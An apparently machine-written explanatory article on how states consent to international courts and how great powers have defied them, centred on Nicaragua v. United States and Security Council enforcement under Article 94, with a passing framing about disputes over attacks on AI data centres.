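# Great-power defiance of international courts, from Nicaragua v. United States to the South China Sea, and its meaning for strikes on AI facilities

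## How states consent to international courts, and what counts as defiance

International courts decide legal disputes between states. The best known is the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague, the principal court of the United Nations, whose fifteen judges serve nine-year terms. It has no police force and cannot make a government attend. Since the 1970s several of the most powerful states have refused to take part in cases, withdrawn their agreement to be sued, rejected rulings as void, carried on despite orders to stop, or used a Security Council veto to block enforcement. The most famous examples are Nicaragua's suit against the United States in the 1980s and the Philippines' arbitration against China over the South China Sea. This record is also the best available guide to a newer kind of dispute, over attacks on data centres where companies or governments train and run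 AI systems.

An international court, unlike a national one, needs the defendant's consent to try a case. All 193 UN members are parties to the *Statute of the International Court of Justice*, the ICJ's founding treaty, but that alone does not allow anyone to sue them there. The respondent (the state being sued) must also have agreed, through a separate act, to let the judges decide. That consent gives the court jurisdiction, its legal power to decide a particular dispute. Only states can be parties to a case, so no company or individual can sue there.

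### Four ways of consenting

The simplest way for two states to consent to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) is a special agreement, a treaty that refers an existing dispute to the court. The United States and Canada did this with their maritime boundary in the Gulf of Maine, which a chamber of the ICJ drew in 1984.

States can consent before any dispute exists through a compromissory clause, an article in a treaty on some other subject that sends later disputes about that treaty to a named court or tribunal. More than 300 treaties give the ICJ jurisdiction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *What is the International Court of Justice?*, a Reuters explainer of 19 November 2026. That day, the judges ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, in a case that Gambia brought under the clause in the 1948 Genocide Convention. Myanmar had never accepted the court's jurisdiction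 in general, but joining the convention was enough to give the court jurisdiction over this case.

A compromissory clause gives a court jurisdiction only over disputes about the treaty that contains it. Judges whose jurisdiction comes from the Genocide Convention cannot rule on whether an invasion broke the UN Charter, so applicants often have to fit a broad grievance into a narrow treaty. A state can sometimes join a treaty but reject its compromissory clause by attaching a reservation, which excludes certain disputes or obligations from what the state accepts. China and the United States both did this with the Genocide Convention. Arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) is harder to avoid, because Annex VII allows one party to start a case alone, and an outside official appoints the arbitrators if the respondent will not help choose them.

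The widest form of consent is the optional clause, Article 36(2) of the Statute. A state that makes an optional clause declaration agrees in advance to be sued by any other state that has made one. The suit can concern a treaty, any other question of international law, a fact that would amount to a breach, or the reparation due for a breach. Lawyers call this accepting compulsory jurisdiction, although making a declaration is voluntary. The arrangement is reciprocal, so a state that has made no declaration cannot use the clause to sue one that has, and a respondent may rely on the exclusions in the applicant's declaration as well as those in its own.

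Those exclusions can be broad. Romania's declaration, included in the United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, excludes any dispute connected with armed conflict or self-defence, so no state could use it to sue Romania over an air strike. Because exclusions apply reciprocally, a state that had bombed Romania could invoke the same exclusion to keep the case out of court.

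The last route is *forum prorogatum*, in which the applicant files first, acknowledges that the respondent has not consented, and invites it to do so. The ICJ used to enter such applications in its General List of cases even when the respondent had already declined, but it stopped under rules adopted in 1978, as the ICJ (2019) explains in its handbook. Respondents occasionally accept. Harvard Law School's *France Consents to Jurisdiction of the ICJ in Claim Filed by* (2006), a short notice on a suit by Djibouti, reports that France consented only to the claims Djibouti had filed. France took part, and in 2008 the judges found against it on one point.

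### The permanent members and the optional clause

*Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction* (Karsu, 2026) reports that Iceland's optional clause declaration of 26 February 2026 brought the number of accepting states to 75. Reuters still gave 75 in November. These states make up well under half of the UN's membership and include only one of the five permanent members of the Security Council, each of which can veto its substantive decisions.

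Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom has a declaration in force accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. On 5 December 1972, the government in Beijing told the UN that it did not recognise China's 1946 declaration, which it said the "defunct" Chinese government had made. France gave notice that it was ending its declaration in January 1974, and the United States did so in October 1985, during Nicaragua's suit against it. Russia is not on the UN's list of states that have made declarations, which includes states whose declarations have lapsed.

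Britain's consent to the ICJ's jurisdiction has broad exceptions. Its current declaration, of 22 February 2017, excludes disputes with any present or former member of the Commonwealth, which removes India, Australia and more than fifty other states. It also excludes disputes over nuclear weapons, unless the other nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty have also consented and joined the case. Only months before the declaration, the ICJ had dismissed a case the Marshall Islands brought against Britain over nuclear disarmament. An applicant must also give six months' written notice before suing.

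Since August 2023, Canada has also required applicants to give six months' notice before filing a case against it. Because Canada can change the terms of its declaration as soon as it notifies the UN, it can use those six months to exclude the dispute. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, calls this an effective withdrawal. Britain could do much the same, since the government can end its declaration by giving notice. The count of 75 states with declarations therefore probably overstates how many an applicant could bring before the court against their will.

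### Whom a ruling binds

A judgment is the ICJ's final decision in a case. It binds the parties for that case only, and neither can appeal (Articles 59 and 60 of the Statute). Under Article 94(1) of the UN Charter, every member also undertakes to comply with the ICJ's decision in any case to which it is a party. If one party does not comply, the other may turn to the Security Council under Article 94(2).

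Provisional measures are emergency orders to protect the rights in dispute before the judges have finally decided on jurisdiction or the merits. They also bind the parties, but for decades governments could argue otherwise because Article 41 is softly worded, allowing the court to "indicate" measures that "ought to be taken". The ICJ settled the point only in 2001, in *LaGrand*, a case Germany brought over two German brothers on death row in Arizona. The United States had let one of them be executed despite such an order.

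An arbitral tribunal is a panel that sits for a single dispute, and its decision is called an award. Under UNCLOS, an award is final and binds both parties, as a judgment does. But Article 94 of the Charter covers only the ICJ, so the winner of an award has no special route to the Security Council.

Advisory opinions are not binding. The ICJ gives them in answer to legal questions from authorised UN organs and agencies, and the proceedings have no parties. A government that disregards an opinion breaks no duty to the court, but it may well be breaking the legal rules the opinion describes, which already bound it.

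### Deciding without the respondent

A government that dislikes a case usually starts by arguing that the court has no jurisdiction. Under Article 36(6) of the ICJ Statute, the judges decide that question themselves. Without this rule, any respondent could end a case by claiming it had never consented. UNCLOS tribunals have the same power. Objecting to jurisdiction is a normal part of litigation, and respondents quite often succeed.

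Some governments refuse to take part at all, which lawyers call non-appearance, but the case continues without them. Under Article 53 the applicant may ask the court to decide in its favour. It does not win by default, as it might in a national court, because the judges must first satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded in fact and law. They hear only the applicant in the courtroom and have to look for the absent state's arguments in letters, public statements and official documents. The absent state remains a party and is bound by the ruling, but it loses the chance to challenge the applicant's evidence.

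Arbitration works much the same way. India did not appear at a three-day hearing in April 2026 in Pakistan's case over the Indus Waters Treaty, and the tribunal went ahead with Pakistan alone, according to the Centre for International Law's *The International Courts & Tribunals Bulletin* (2026).

### Five forms of defiance

Defiance, in what follows, means any of five acts towards a court. They differ a good deal in law.

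| Act | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Refusing to appear | Lawful: the Statute contains no duty to attend. The case continues. |
| Withdrawing consent | Usually lawful for future cases, subject to any notice period the state has promised. No effect on a case already filed. |
| Denying a ruling's validity | Legitimate as an argument put to the judges. Once they have ruled, the denial does not release the state from the ruling. |
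| Not carrying out a ruling | Unlawful for judgments, provisional measures and awards. |
| Blocking enforcement | The Charter gives permanent members a veto, but using it does not cancel the duty to comply. |

A respondent cannot escape a pending ICJ case by withdrawing its consent to jurisdiction, because the court looks at whether consent existed on the day the applicant filed. Kenya notified the UN of its withdrawal on 24 September 2021, seven years into Somalia's suit over their maritime boundary, and the judgment issued eighteen days later still bound it. Notice periods for withdrawal also vary, with Switzerland promising a year and Poland six months.

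France did several of these things in the Nuclear Tests cases. On 9 May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. Australia relied on a 1928 treaty on the peaceful settlement of disputes and, in the alternative, on the optional clause (ICJ, 1974). France had a declaration in force at the time, but it excluded disputes over national defence. France replied that the court manifestly lacked jurisdiction, filed no pleadings and stayed away from the hearings, according to the ICJ's overview of *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)*. On 22 June the court ordered France to avoid tests that caused radioactive fallout on the two countries' territory until it gave judgment. France began a new series about a month later and carried out another in 1974.

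On 10 January 1974 France also ended its optional clause declaration. JURIST's *Vanuatu sues France over Pacific Islands and Exclusive Economic Zone dispute* (2026) attributes the exit to adverse holdings in these cases. That is right only if it means the emergency orders, because the judgments came eleven months later, on 20 December 1974, and did not go against France. By then the French government had announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere after the 1974 series. The judges treated the announcements as a binding undertaking and found that nothing remained to decide, so the emergency orders lapsed, according to the ICJ's summary. The judges did not decide whether the court had jurisdiction.

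France could lawfully refuse to appear before the court. It could also lawfully end its declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction, though this could affect only later suits. Under the law since *LaGrand*, its tests after the court's order of 22 June 1973 would count as a clear breach, but in 1973 a French lawyer could still argue that the order was only advice. It is hard to tell how much the lawsuits did to end atmospheric testing, compared with protests in the region and France's growing ability to test underground.

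A current dispute between Vanuatu and France falls just outside all five senses of defiance, because France has no consent to withdraw in the case and no ruling to disobey. At the end of August 2026, Vanuatu applied to the ICJ for recognition of its sovereignty over Matthew and Hunter, two uninhabited volcanic islands that France holds as part of New Caledonia. Awsaf (2026) notes in *Islands Held in Trust* that neither state has an optional clause declaration, so Vanuatu could only file and invite France to consent. Awsaf argues that France's duties towards New Caledonia, which the UN lists as a non-self-governing territory, should push it to accept. France had not done so by early December, according to *Port Vila takes Paris to UN maritime tribunal* (Islands Business, 2026).

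The arbitration that Vanuatu began in October is different, because France agreed to the Annex VII procedure when it joined UNCLOS. Vanuatu is asking the tribunal to classify the islands as rocks that cannot sustain human habitation or an economic life of their own. The tribunal cannot decide who owns them. France now claims roughly 350,000 square kilometres of ocean around the islands, and classifying them as rocks would reduce their waters from a 200-nautical-mile economic zone to a 12-mile territorial sea. Nicolas Metzdorf, a pro-Paris lawmaker from New Caledonia, has already dismissed international rulings outright, though his remark does not commit the French government. France may object to the tribunal's jurisdiction, and the arbitrators would then rule on the objection. It may also refuse to take part, which would be a lawful form of defiance. If France lost and kept enforcing a 200-mile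 zone around the islands, it would be violating a binding award.

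## Nicaragua v. United States: refusing to appear and withdrawing consent

In July 1979 the Sandinistas, a left-wing revolutionary movement, overthrew the Somoza dictatorship in Nicaragua. From 1981 the Reagan administration armed, trained and paid the contras, rebels who fought the Sandinistas, many of them from camps in Honduras. The administration accused the Sandinistas of sending weapons to guerrillas in El Salvador. In early 1984 the CIA had mines laid in Nicaragua's harbours. Nicaragua went to the Security Council on 4 April, and the United States vetoed the draft resolution.

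On Friday 6 April 1984, expecting a lawsuit, Secretary of State George Shultz notified the UN Secretary-General that the American optional clause declaration of 1946 would no longer cover disputes with Central American states or disputes arising from events in the region. He said the change would take effect at once and last two years, to help regional peace talks. But in the 1946 declaration the United States had promised to give six months' notice before ending it. Nicaragua filed its case on Monday 9 April. Three days later, in *The Case for Ignoring the World Court*, a short paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Yale (1984) called the administration's decision reassuring.

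The administration at first contested the case before the court. It asked the judges to strike the case from their list, but on 10 May 1984 they refused and ordered provisional measures, telling the United States to stop restricting access to Nicaraguan ports, in particular by laying mines. The United States did not resume the mining, which had caused an outcry in Congress, but it continued to support the contras. In October a large American legal team argued in The Hague that the court had no jurisdiction. A junior member of the team, Joan Donoghue, later became the court's president.

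### Why the court found that it had jurisdiction

On 26 November 1984 the International Court of Justice decided by fifteen votes to one that it could hear the case. Its judgment, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1984), gives two separate grounds for jurisdiction: the pair of optional clause declarations and a trade treaty.

To use the American declaration, Nicaragua needed one of its own. Its only declaration was a sentence from 1929 unconditionally accepting the jurisdiction of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor under the League of Nations. Nicaragua had signed that court's founding protocol, but it also had to ratify it and send the ratification document to the League in Geneva. Its legislature approved ratification in 1935, and in November 1939 its foreign ministry telegraphed that the document would follow, but the League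 had no record of receiving it. Nicaragua's representative told the ICJ's judges that wartime attacks on shipping might explain the loss.

Under Article 36(5) of the ICJ Statute, declarations made for the old court count for the new one if they are "still in force". The United States argued that Nicaragua's declaration could not still be in force because it had never bound Nicaragua. The majority noted that the word "binding" does not appear in the article. In its view, the declaration had been valid since 1929 and had no expiry date. It needed only a ratified court statute to take effect, and Nicaragua met that condition in 1945 by ratifying the UN Charter, which includes the ICJ Statute. The French text supported this reading, because its drafters had avoided the usual French for "in force" and referred instead to declarations whose duration had not yet expired.

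The majority also treated Nicaragua's later silence as consent. For nearly forty years the court's publications had listed the country among those accepting compulsory jurisdiction, though the yearbooks usually carried a footnote about the missing document, and Nicaragua never objected. The judges inferred from Shultz's letter that Washington, too, had believed Nicaragua was bound. American lawyers had contrary evidence. In 1943 the US ambassador had reported that Nicaragua did not appear to be legally bound, and in 1956 Nicaragua's ambassador in Washington had reportedly expressed doubt. The court found this evidence insufficient to stop Nicaragua from relying on the declaration.

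This was the most contested part of the judgment, passing by eleven votes to five, according to the International Court of Justice's summary, *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1984). The judges who voted against it came from the United States, Britain, West Germany, Italy and Japan. The French judge voted with the majority.

Shultz's letter could not take effect before 6 October 1984 because the United States had promised six months' notice. It had made that promise voluntarily, but other states could then rely on it. American lawyers argued that the notice period applied only to termination, and that the letter only modified the declaration. The judges thought the label made no difference, since the letter was meant to temporarily end part of the US acceptance.

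The United States also argued that Nicaragua could have ended its own declaration immediately, because it had no notice period, and that reciprocity gave the United States the same freedom towards Nicaragua. The court answered that reciprocity applies to the disputes a state agrees to submit, not to the formalities for entering or leaving the system. It added that good faith seemed to require reasonable notice even where a declaration has no notice clause, and that three days would not have been enough.

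The second ground was a treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation that the two countries had signed in 1956. Its compromissory clause gave the ICJ jurisdiction over any dispute about the treaty that diplomacy had not settled. Nicaragua argued that mines and armed attacks violated the freedom of commerce and navigation that the treaty guaranteed. The United States objected that Nicaragua had raised the treaty late and had never mentioned it in negotiations. The judges thought it made no sense to require Nicaragua to start a new case over the same events, and they accepted this ground by fourteen votes to two. Four of the five judges who had rejected the declarations as a basis for jurisdiction accepted the treaty, so only Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, voted against jurisdiction altogether. Even if Shultz's letter had worked, the United States would probably still have faced a narrower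 case about shipping and trade.

One American objection remained unresolved until the final judgment. In 1946 the Senate had added a reservation excluding disputes "arising under a multilateral treaty" from the court's jurisdiction unless all parties to the treaty affected by the decision were also parties to the case. Nicaragua relied on the UN Charter and the Charter of the Organization of American States, among other treaties, and the United States argued that a ruling would affect Honduras, Costa Rica and El Salvador. The judges said they could not tell which states a decision would affect until they had reached it. In any case, they said, the reservation could not remove the whole dispute, because the bans on force and intervention also exist as customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. The United States objected that Nicaragua's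 customary claims only restated the Charter.

A different reservation, named after Senator Tom Connally, excluded domestic matters "as determined by the United States of America" from the court's jurisdiction. The administration told the court that it would not invoke this reservation. A war in Central America was hardly a domestic matter, and the decision suggests that in 1984 the American lawyers still hoped to win by argument.

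### The walkout and the end of American consent

The United States lost its challenge to the court's jurisdiction in November 1984. On 18 January 1985 its representative told the court that the United States "intends not to participate in any further proceedings", as the ICJ reported in a press release. In his letter he repeated that the court had no jurisdiction, thereby rejecting the November ruling.

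The Reagan Library's *Nicaragua's World Court Case/Nicaragua's ICJ Case*, a folder from the files of John Roberts, then a White House lawyer and later Chief Justice, includes a Justice Department memorandum listed under 10 January, eight days before the walkout. In it, the department's lawyers advised that the president had the power to stop taking part and, under American law, could decline to carry out an adverse judgment immediately. They thought that staying away would break no treaty, but warned that critics might call non-compliance a breach of the UN Charter, the 1946 declaration and the 1956 treaty. They expected Nicaragua to continue the case alone, and recalled that the United States had done so when Iran refused to appear in the case over the hostages at the American embassy in Tehran.

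On 1 May 1985 President Reagan imposed a trade embargo on Nicaragua, and his government gave a year's notice to end the 1956 treaty. On 7 October it gave notice ending the optional clause declaration. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's chief lawyer, called the declaration an experiment that had failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rejects 'Compulsory' World Court Jurisdiction* (1985). He said there had been reason in 1946 to hope that nearly every state would eventually accept compulsory jurisdiction, but by 1985 only about a quarter of UN members had. The United States would still go to the court by special agreement or where a treaty required it. Paul Reichler, an American lawyer acting for Nicaragua, objected that his country was taking the Soviet Union as its role model.

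This time the United States observed the six-month notice period, and its declaration ended on 7 April 1986. It withdrew because the judges had agreed to hear the case. Popular accounts often present the withdrawal as a response to losing the case, but the United States gave notice more than ten months after the ruling on jurisdiction, and the declaration lapsed eleven weeks before the judgment on the merits. The withdrawal could protect it only from later suits.

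### The judgment of 27 June 1986

The judges gave their final judgment without the United States present on 27 June 1986. They first returned to the Senate's reservation and held, by eleven votes to four, that it did apply (International Court of Justice, *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, 1986). The United States had defended its use of force as protection for El Salvador, so any ruling on that claim would affect El Salvador, which was not a party to the case. The court therefore set aside the UN Charter and the other multilateral treaties and decided the case under customary law and the 1956 treaty.

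This did little to help the United States, because the judges found that the customary rules on the use of force largely matched those in the UN Charter. Their account of these rules became one of the most cited texts on the subject.

Under customary law, a state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack, a term the court reserved for the gravest uses of force. Sending armed bands across a border can qualify if its scale and effects resemble those of an attack by regular troops. Giving rebels weapons or supplies does not qualify, although it may be unlawful for other reasons. The judges accepted that arms had passed through Nicaragua to the Salvadoran guerrillas until early 1981. They did not find it proved that the Nicaraguan government was responsible, or that a significant flow had continued later.

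Collective self-defence, meaning force used to help another state under attack, also requires the victim to declare that it has suffered an armed attack and to ask for help. El Salvador formally did so only in August 1984, years after the United States began backing the contras. The court also found the American measures neither necessary nor proportionate, because they started well after El Salvador had beaten off the guerrillas' main offensive.

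The rule against intervention forbids a state to coerce another over matters that each state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. The United States broke this rule by arming and financing the contras to force change in such matters. But the judges did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' own atrocities, because Nicaragua had not shown that Washington had effective control of the operations in which the contras committed them.

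| Decision in 1986 | Vote | Judges against |
|---|---|---|
| The reservation on multilateral treaties applies | 11–4 | Ruda, Elias, Sette-Camara, Ni |
| Collective self-defence does not justify the American actions | 12–3 | Oda, Schwebel, Jennings |
| Arming, training and financing the contras was unlawful intervention | 12–3 | Oda, Schwebel, Jennings |
| Direct attacks on ports and other sites were an unlawful use of force | 12–3 | Oda, Schwebel, Jennings |
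| Mining the harbours also broke the 1956 treaty | 14–1 | Schwebel |
| The United States must stop its unlawful acts and pay for breaches of customary law | 12–3 | Oda, Schwebel, Jennings |
| The court will fix the sum if the parties cannot agree | 14–1 | Schwebel |

Envío's *World Court Sides with Justice* (1986), published by a Jesuit university in Managua, notes that only the last of the judgment's sixteen decisions was unanimous. In it, the court reminded both countries of their duty to settle disputes peacefully. The judges refused Nicaragua's request for an initial payment of $370.2 million before its losses were fully assessed.

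### The American case against the court

The fullest account of the American position is the statement that accompanied the walkout. Its main arguments already appear in a State Department draft of December 1984, preserved at the Reagan Library. In the draft, officials called the Central American conflict "an inherently political problem that is not appropriate for judicial resolution", said Nicaragua was using the court for propaganda while trying to subvert its neighbours, and maintained that no court proceeding could compromise the sovereign right of collective self-defence.

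American counsel had made a more careful version of this argument in The Hague. They said that a court needs settled facts, that the facts keep changing in a continuing war, and that only a political body such as the Security Council could supervise the fighting as it developed. The judges replied that the Charter gives the Council "primary" but not exclusive responsibility for peace. If the facts proved hard to establish, the claimant might lose for lack of proof, but that was no reason to refuse to hear the case. They also recalled that in the 1950s the United States itself had filed seven cases over attacks on its military aircraft, which did not proceed only because the other governments refused to consent. Counsel answered that those incidents were over, unlike the war in Nicaragua. The judges, including Schwebel, unanimously rejected the argument and found the case admissible.

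The complaints about fairness had more support. El Salvador had asked to take part in the jurisdiction phase, and six of the fifteen judges voting opposed the court's decision to turn it down without a hearing. El Salvador could have tried again at the merits stage but never did. Still, a state that said it was under attack should surely have had a chance to explain why it wanted to be heard. The drafters also objected that Nicaragua could sue although nobody could have sued Nicaragua. But the judges had said they would probably have held Nicaragua to its declaration if another state had sued it. Honduras had relied on the declaration when it sued Nicaragua in the 1950s, but it also had a special agreement, and the court did not have to rule on the declaration until 1984.

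The United States also objected that proving Nicaragua was arming guerrillas would have meant disclosing intelligence to a court with two judges from Warsaw Pact countries. By staying away, it avoided disclosure but gave up the chance to prove its main defence. Any government that launches an attack based on secret intelligence would have a similar difficulty in court.

Sofaer also wrote to the law professor Anthony D'Amato in December 1985 that if the judges could get round the limits of the American declaration, "clever drafting" could not protect the country in future. D'Amato (1986), in *The United States Should Accept, by a New Declaration, the General Compulsory Jurisdiction of the World Court*, agreed that the court had read its own powers generously but saw no sign that it had ignored the clear meaning of words. He was more critical of the State Department's complaint that the declaration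 had brought three suits against the United States and had never helped it to sue anyone. According to D'Amato, the government had considered suing several times but held back for fear that the other side would use the United States' own Connally reservation against it.

D'Amato proposed a compromise for ongoing wars, under which the court could declare what the law required but could not order anyone to comply. He reasoned that an order to stop fighting might force the Security Council to choose between enforcing a judgment and keeping the peace. The United States made no new declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction, with or without this limit.

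Critics of the ruling cite Judge Schwebel more often than any other judge. In his dissent on jurisdiction (International Court of Justice, 1984), he argued that Article 36(5) preserved declarations already in effect and could not give effect to one that had "never come into force". In his 1986 dissent, which ran to more than two hundred pages, he concluded that Nicaragua had been deeply involved in the Salvadoran insurgency, that this amounted to an armed attack, and that the United States could lawfully respond. He also accused Nicaraguan ministers of misleading the court about the arms shipments. He agreed, however, that the United States had broken the law by mining the harbours without warning foreign ships.

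Schwebel may well have been right about the arms. But the majority held that supplying weapons to rebels was not an armed attack, however many weapons there were, so better evidence of the shipments would probably not have rescued the American defence. To win, the United States would have had to show that Nicaragua had done much more than supply weapons, or persuade the judges to adopt a broader definition of armed attack, which it was not in court to argue for. Sir Robert Jennings, the British judge, also thought the majority's definition too narrow, given how often states fight one another through rebels.

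### What became of the judgment

Two days before the judgment, the House of Representatives approved $100 million for the contras, most of it military aid. Reagan signed the package into law that October. The United States also vetoed Security Council resolutions calling for compliance. Within three years, it had committed all five acts of defiance in a single dispute.

A group of American citizens living in Nicaragua relied on the ruling when they asked a US federal court to stop the funding. An appeals court rejected their suit in 1988. Congress had already ended military aid that February, after the Iran–Contra scandal (officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the profits to the contras) and the Central American presidents' peace plan. Opponents of the aid could cite the judgment, but the scandal and the peace plan explain Congress's decision much better.

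The court still had to set the amount of reparation. Nicaragua filed its detailed claim in March 1988, and the United States did not reply. Sandinovive, a pro-Sandinista website, puts the debt at $17 billion, the figure Sandinista politicians have often used, but no court has endorsed that or any other sum.

In February 1990 the Sandinistas lost an election to Violeta Chamorro, whose government needed American aid. Before handing over power, their majority in the National Assembly passed Law 92, which obliged future governments to pursue the compensation claim. The United States pressed Chamorro to drop it. The Assembly repealed the law in June 1991, and on 12 September Nicaragua told the ICJ that it renounced any further right of action based on the case. The United States welcomed the decision, and the court removed the case from its list on 26 September. The court never set the amount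 of compensation, and the United States paid nothing under the judgment.

Daniel Ortega, the Sandinista leader who had lost to Chamorro, returned to the presidency in 2007. In 2011 he suggested a referendum on whether to demand the $17 billion. In June 2023 his government wrote to the UN Secretary-General asking for payment. The finding that the United States owed reparation still stands, but Nicaragua's 1991 renunciation is a serious obstacle to collecting payment. The court also has no obvious jurisdiction over a new claim, because the American declaration and the 1956 treaty have both ended.

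### Harm to the court and harm to American participation

In January 1985 the State Department warned that the court's course "could do enormous harm to it as an institution". Lori Damrosch, a professor at Columbia Law School, found that warning overstated in *The Impact of the Nicaragua Case on the Court and Its Role* (2012). In 1984, 47 of 161 states, or 29 per cent, had accepted compulsory jurisdiction. By 2011, 66 had, about a third of all states, and the number has grown since. Israel followed the United States in withdrawing its acceptance in 1985, but there was no general withdrawal.

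States did not rush to exclude military disputes from the court's jurisdiction either, though some did. Honduras changed its declaration in 1986, shortly before Nicaragua sued it over the contra camps, but the judges took the case anyway under a regional treaty. Hungary, Greece and Djibouti later excluded various disputes over military action or self-defence. Germany's 2008 exclusion covers the deployment of its forces abroad and the military use of its territory and airspace, so it could block a suit over an air strike that an ally launched from a base in Germany.

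John Dugard, a South African international lawyer, was more positive in Opinio Juris' *LJIL Symposium* (2012), an online discussion of Damrosch's article. He argued that African and Asian states had gained new confidence in the court since 1986. Cases have come from a wider range of countries since then, but the Cold War ended soon after the judgment, so it is hard to say how much of the change the Nicaragua case caused. Dugard also cited Russia's willingness to appear against Georgia, but in March 2022 Russia stayed away from the first hearing in Ukraine's case against it, which weakens the example.

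Damrosch and Dugard agree that the worst effect was on the United States. In September 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev proposed that all five permanent members accept compulsory jurisdiction. The following year the Reagan administration offered instead to let the court decide disputes under certain treaties (Los Angeles Times, *After Rebuffing World Court, U.S. Calls on Moscow to Accept Rulings*), but refused to include national security or the use of force (Los Angeles Times editorial, *Support for World Court*). Damrosch found that the United States was still the court's most active litigant in 2012, mostly in cases brought under treaties. But its distrust had spread to other tribunals. In 2007 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended joining UNCLOS on the condition that each state alone would decide which of its activities were military and therefore exempt from the convention's courts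 and arbitrators.

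## Enforcing a judgment through the Security Council

When the United States rejected the judgment of June 1986, Nicaragua turned to the Security Council, which Article 94(2) of the UN Charter expressly empowers to enforce ICJ judgments. The Council has never used this power, as Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2026) point out in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma*. They largely blame the veto, but the wording of Article 94(2) also gives the winning state very little to rely on.

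### What Article 94(2) allows

The Council's power arises when one side "fails to perform the obligations incumbent upon it under a judgment" (quoted in Wiheba, 2024, *A Primer on the Relationship between the Security Council and the International Court*). The judgment must therefore have required the loser to do something or to stop doing something. Somebody must also establish that the loser has failed to comply. Thailand's representative raised this difficulty in October 1986, according to the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Seven Hundred and Eighteenth Meeting* (1986). He said the Council would have to settle a legal question before it could act, and he thought this might be one reason why no state had used the article before.

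Only "the other party" to the case may ask the Council to enforce a judgment under Article 94(2) of the UN Charter. Other states, such as an ally or a neighbour, can bring a dangerous dispute to the Council under other articles.

The Security Council "may, if it deems necessary" respond, so it has no duty to act. The League of Nations Covenant was stricter on paper, stating that the League's Council "shall propose" steps to give effect to a ruling that a state had not carried out. In January 2002 Honduras asked the Security Council to help enforce a 1992 judgment on its border with El Salvador. The Council took no action, even though neither country has a veto. It has been more useful when both sides wanted its help. After Libya lost its claim to the Aouzou Strip, a desert border region, to Chad in 1994, the two governments agreed on a Libyan withdrawal and the Council sent observers to monitor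 it.

If the Council acts, it can make non-binding recommendations or "decide upon measures", which all UN members must carry out. These could include sanctions. Lawyers disagree about whether the Council would first have to find a threat to peace, as it must before imposing sanctions under Chapter VII of the Charter.

The word "judgment" in Article 94(2) also causes a problem because it is narrower than "decision", the word used in Article 94(1), where states promise to comply with the court's rulings. "Decision" is broad enough to include the court's emergency orders. The French text of Article 94(2) is also narrower, using *arrêt*, the usual term for a final judgment.

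In 1951 Britain tested whether the Security Council could enforce the ICJ's emergency orders. Iran had nationalised its oil industry, which the British-controlled Anglo-Iranian Oil Company ran, and Britain sued. On 5 July the court ordered both governments to let the company keep working under its existing management until it decided the case. Iran rejected the order and withdrew its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. At the end of September Britain asked the Council to call on Iran to comply. Its representative argued that a final judgment would be worth little if the respondent could first destroy what the case was about, and that the court has to notify the Council of its emergency orders, presumably so that the Council can act on them. Mohammad Mossadegh, Iran's prime minister, travelled to New York to reply that the court had no jurisdiction and that the Council could enforce only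 final judgments.

The Council avoided the question by postponing the debate on 19 October until the court had ruled on its own jurisdiction. In July 1952 the judges found, by nine votes to five, that the court had no jurisdiction, and the order lapsed. The British judge voted with the majority. If the Council had enforced the order in 1951, it would have done so in a case the court had no power to hear. This is probably the best practical argument for reading "judgment" narrowly.

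The Council can still respond to an emergency order under its general powers. In April 1993, eight days after the ICJ issued an order in Bosnia's genocide case against Yugoslavia, the Council took note of it in Resolution 819. But in that case the applicant has no special right to be heard on enforcement. This matters more now because the court made eight emergency orders in the year to July 2024, compared with ten in its first fifty years, according to Garay and colleagues. A government whose data centres were under attack would also need an order within weeks, long before any final judgment.

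### The two American vetoes of 1986

President Daniel Ortega put Nicaragua's case to the Council in person on 29 July 1986. Congo, Ghana, Madagascar, Trinidad and Tobago and the United Arab Emirates sponsored a draft resolution that stated general principles and urgently called for full compliance with the judgment. On 31 July eleven of the fifteen members voted for it, the United States voted against, and Britain, France and Thailand abstained, according to the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Seven Hundred and Fourth Meeting* (1986). The draft failed because the United States is a permanent member and its vote against was a veto.

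Nicaragua tried again that autumn. In her *Letter dated 17 October 1986 from the Permanent Representative of Nicaragua*, Nora Astorga asked for an emergency meeting, this time expressly under Article 94. President Reagan signed the new aid for the contras into law the next day. India's representative said Nicaragua was perhaps the first government to use Article 94 to seek compliance with a judgment, according to the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Seven Hundred and Sixteenth Meeting* (1986).

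The same five states sponsored the second text, the UN Security Council's *Draft resolution* (1986) of 28 October. They recalled that the court settles disputes about its own jurisdiction, noted that the United States was still financing the contras, and "urgently" called for "full and immediate compliance". They also asked the Secretary-General to keep the Council informed. They proposed no sanctions and set no deadline. Every member voted as it had in July, eleven to one with three abstentions.

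Vernon Walters, the American ambassador, defended the vetoes on political and legal grounds. Politically, he objected that the drafts reduced a regional conflict to a quarrel between the United States and Nicaragua and left out what the Sandinistas had done to their neighbours and their own people. Legally, he argued that the United States had never consented to the case, so a complaint under Article 94 had no merit. Spain's representative answered that under the court's Statute the judges decide whether they have jurisdiction, and that they had done so. Walters replied that no court can give itself jurisdiction where none exists, an argument the Statute's rule is meant to stop losing states from relying on.

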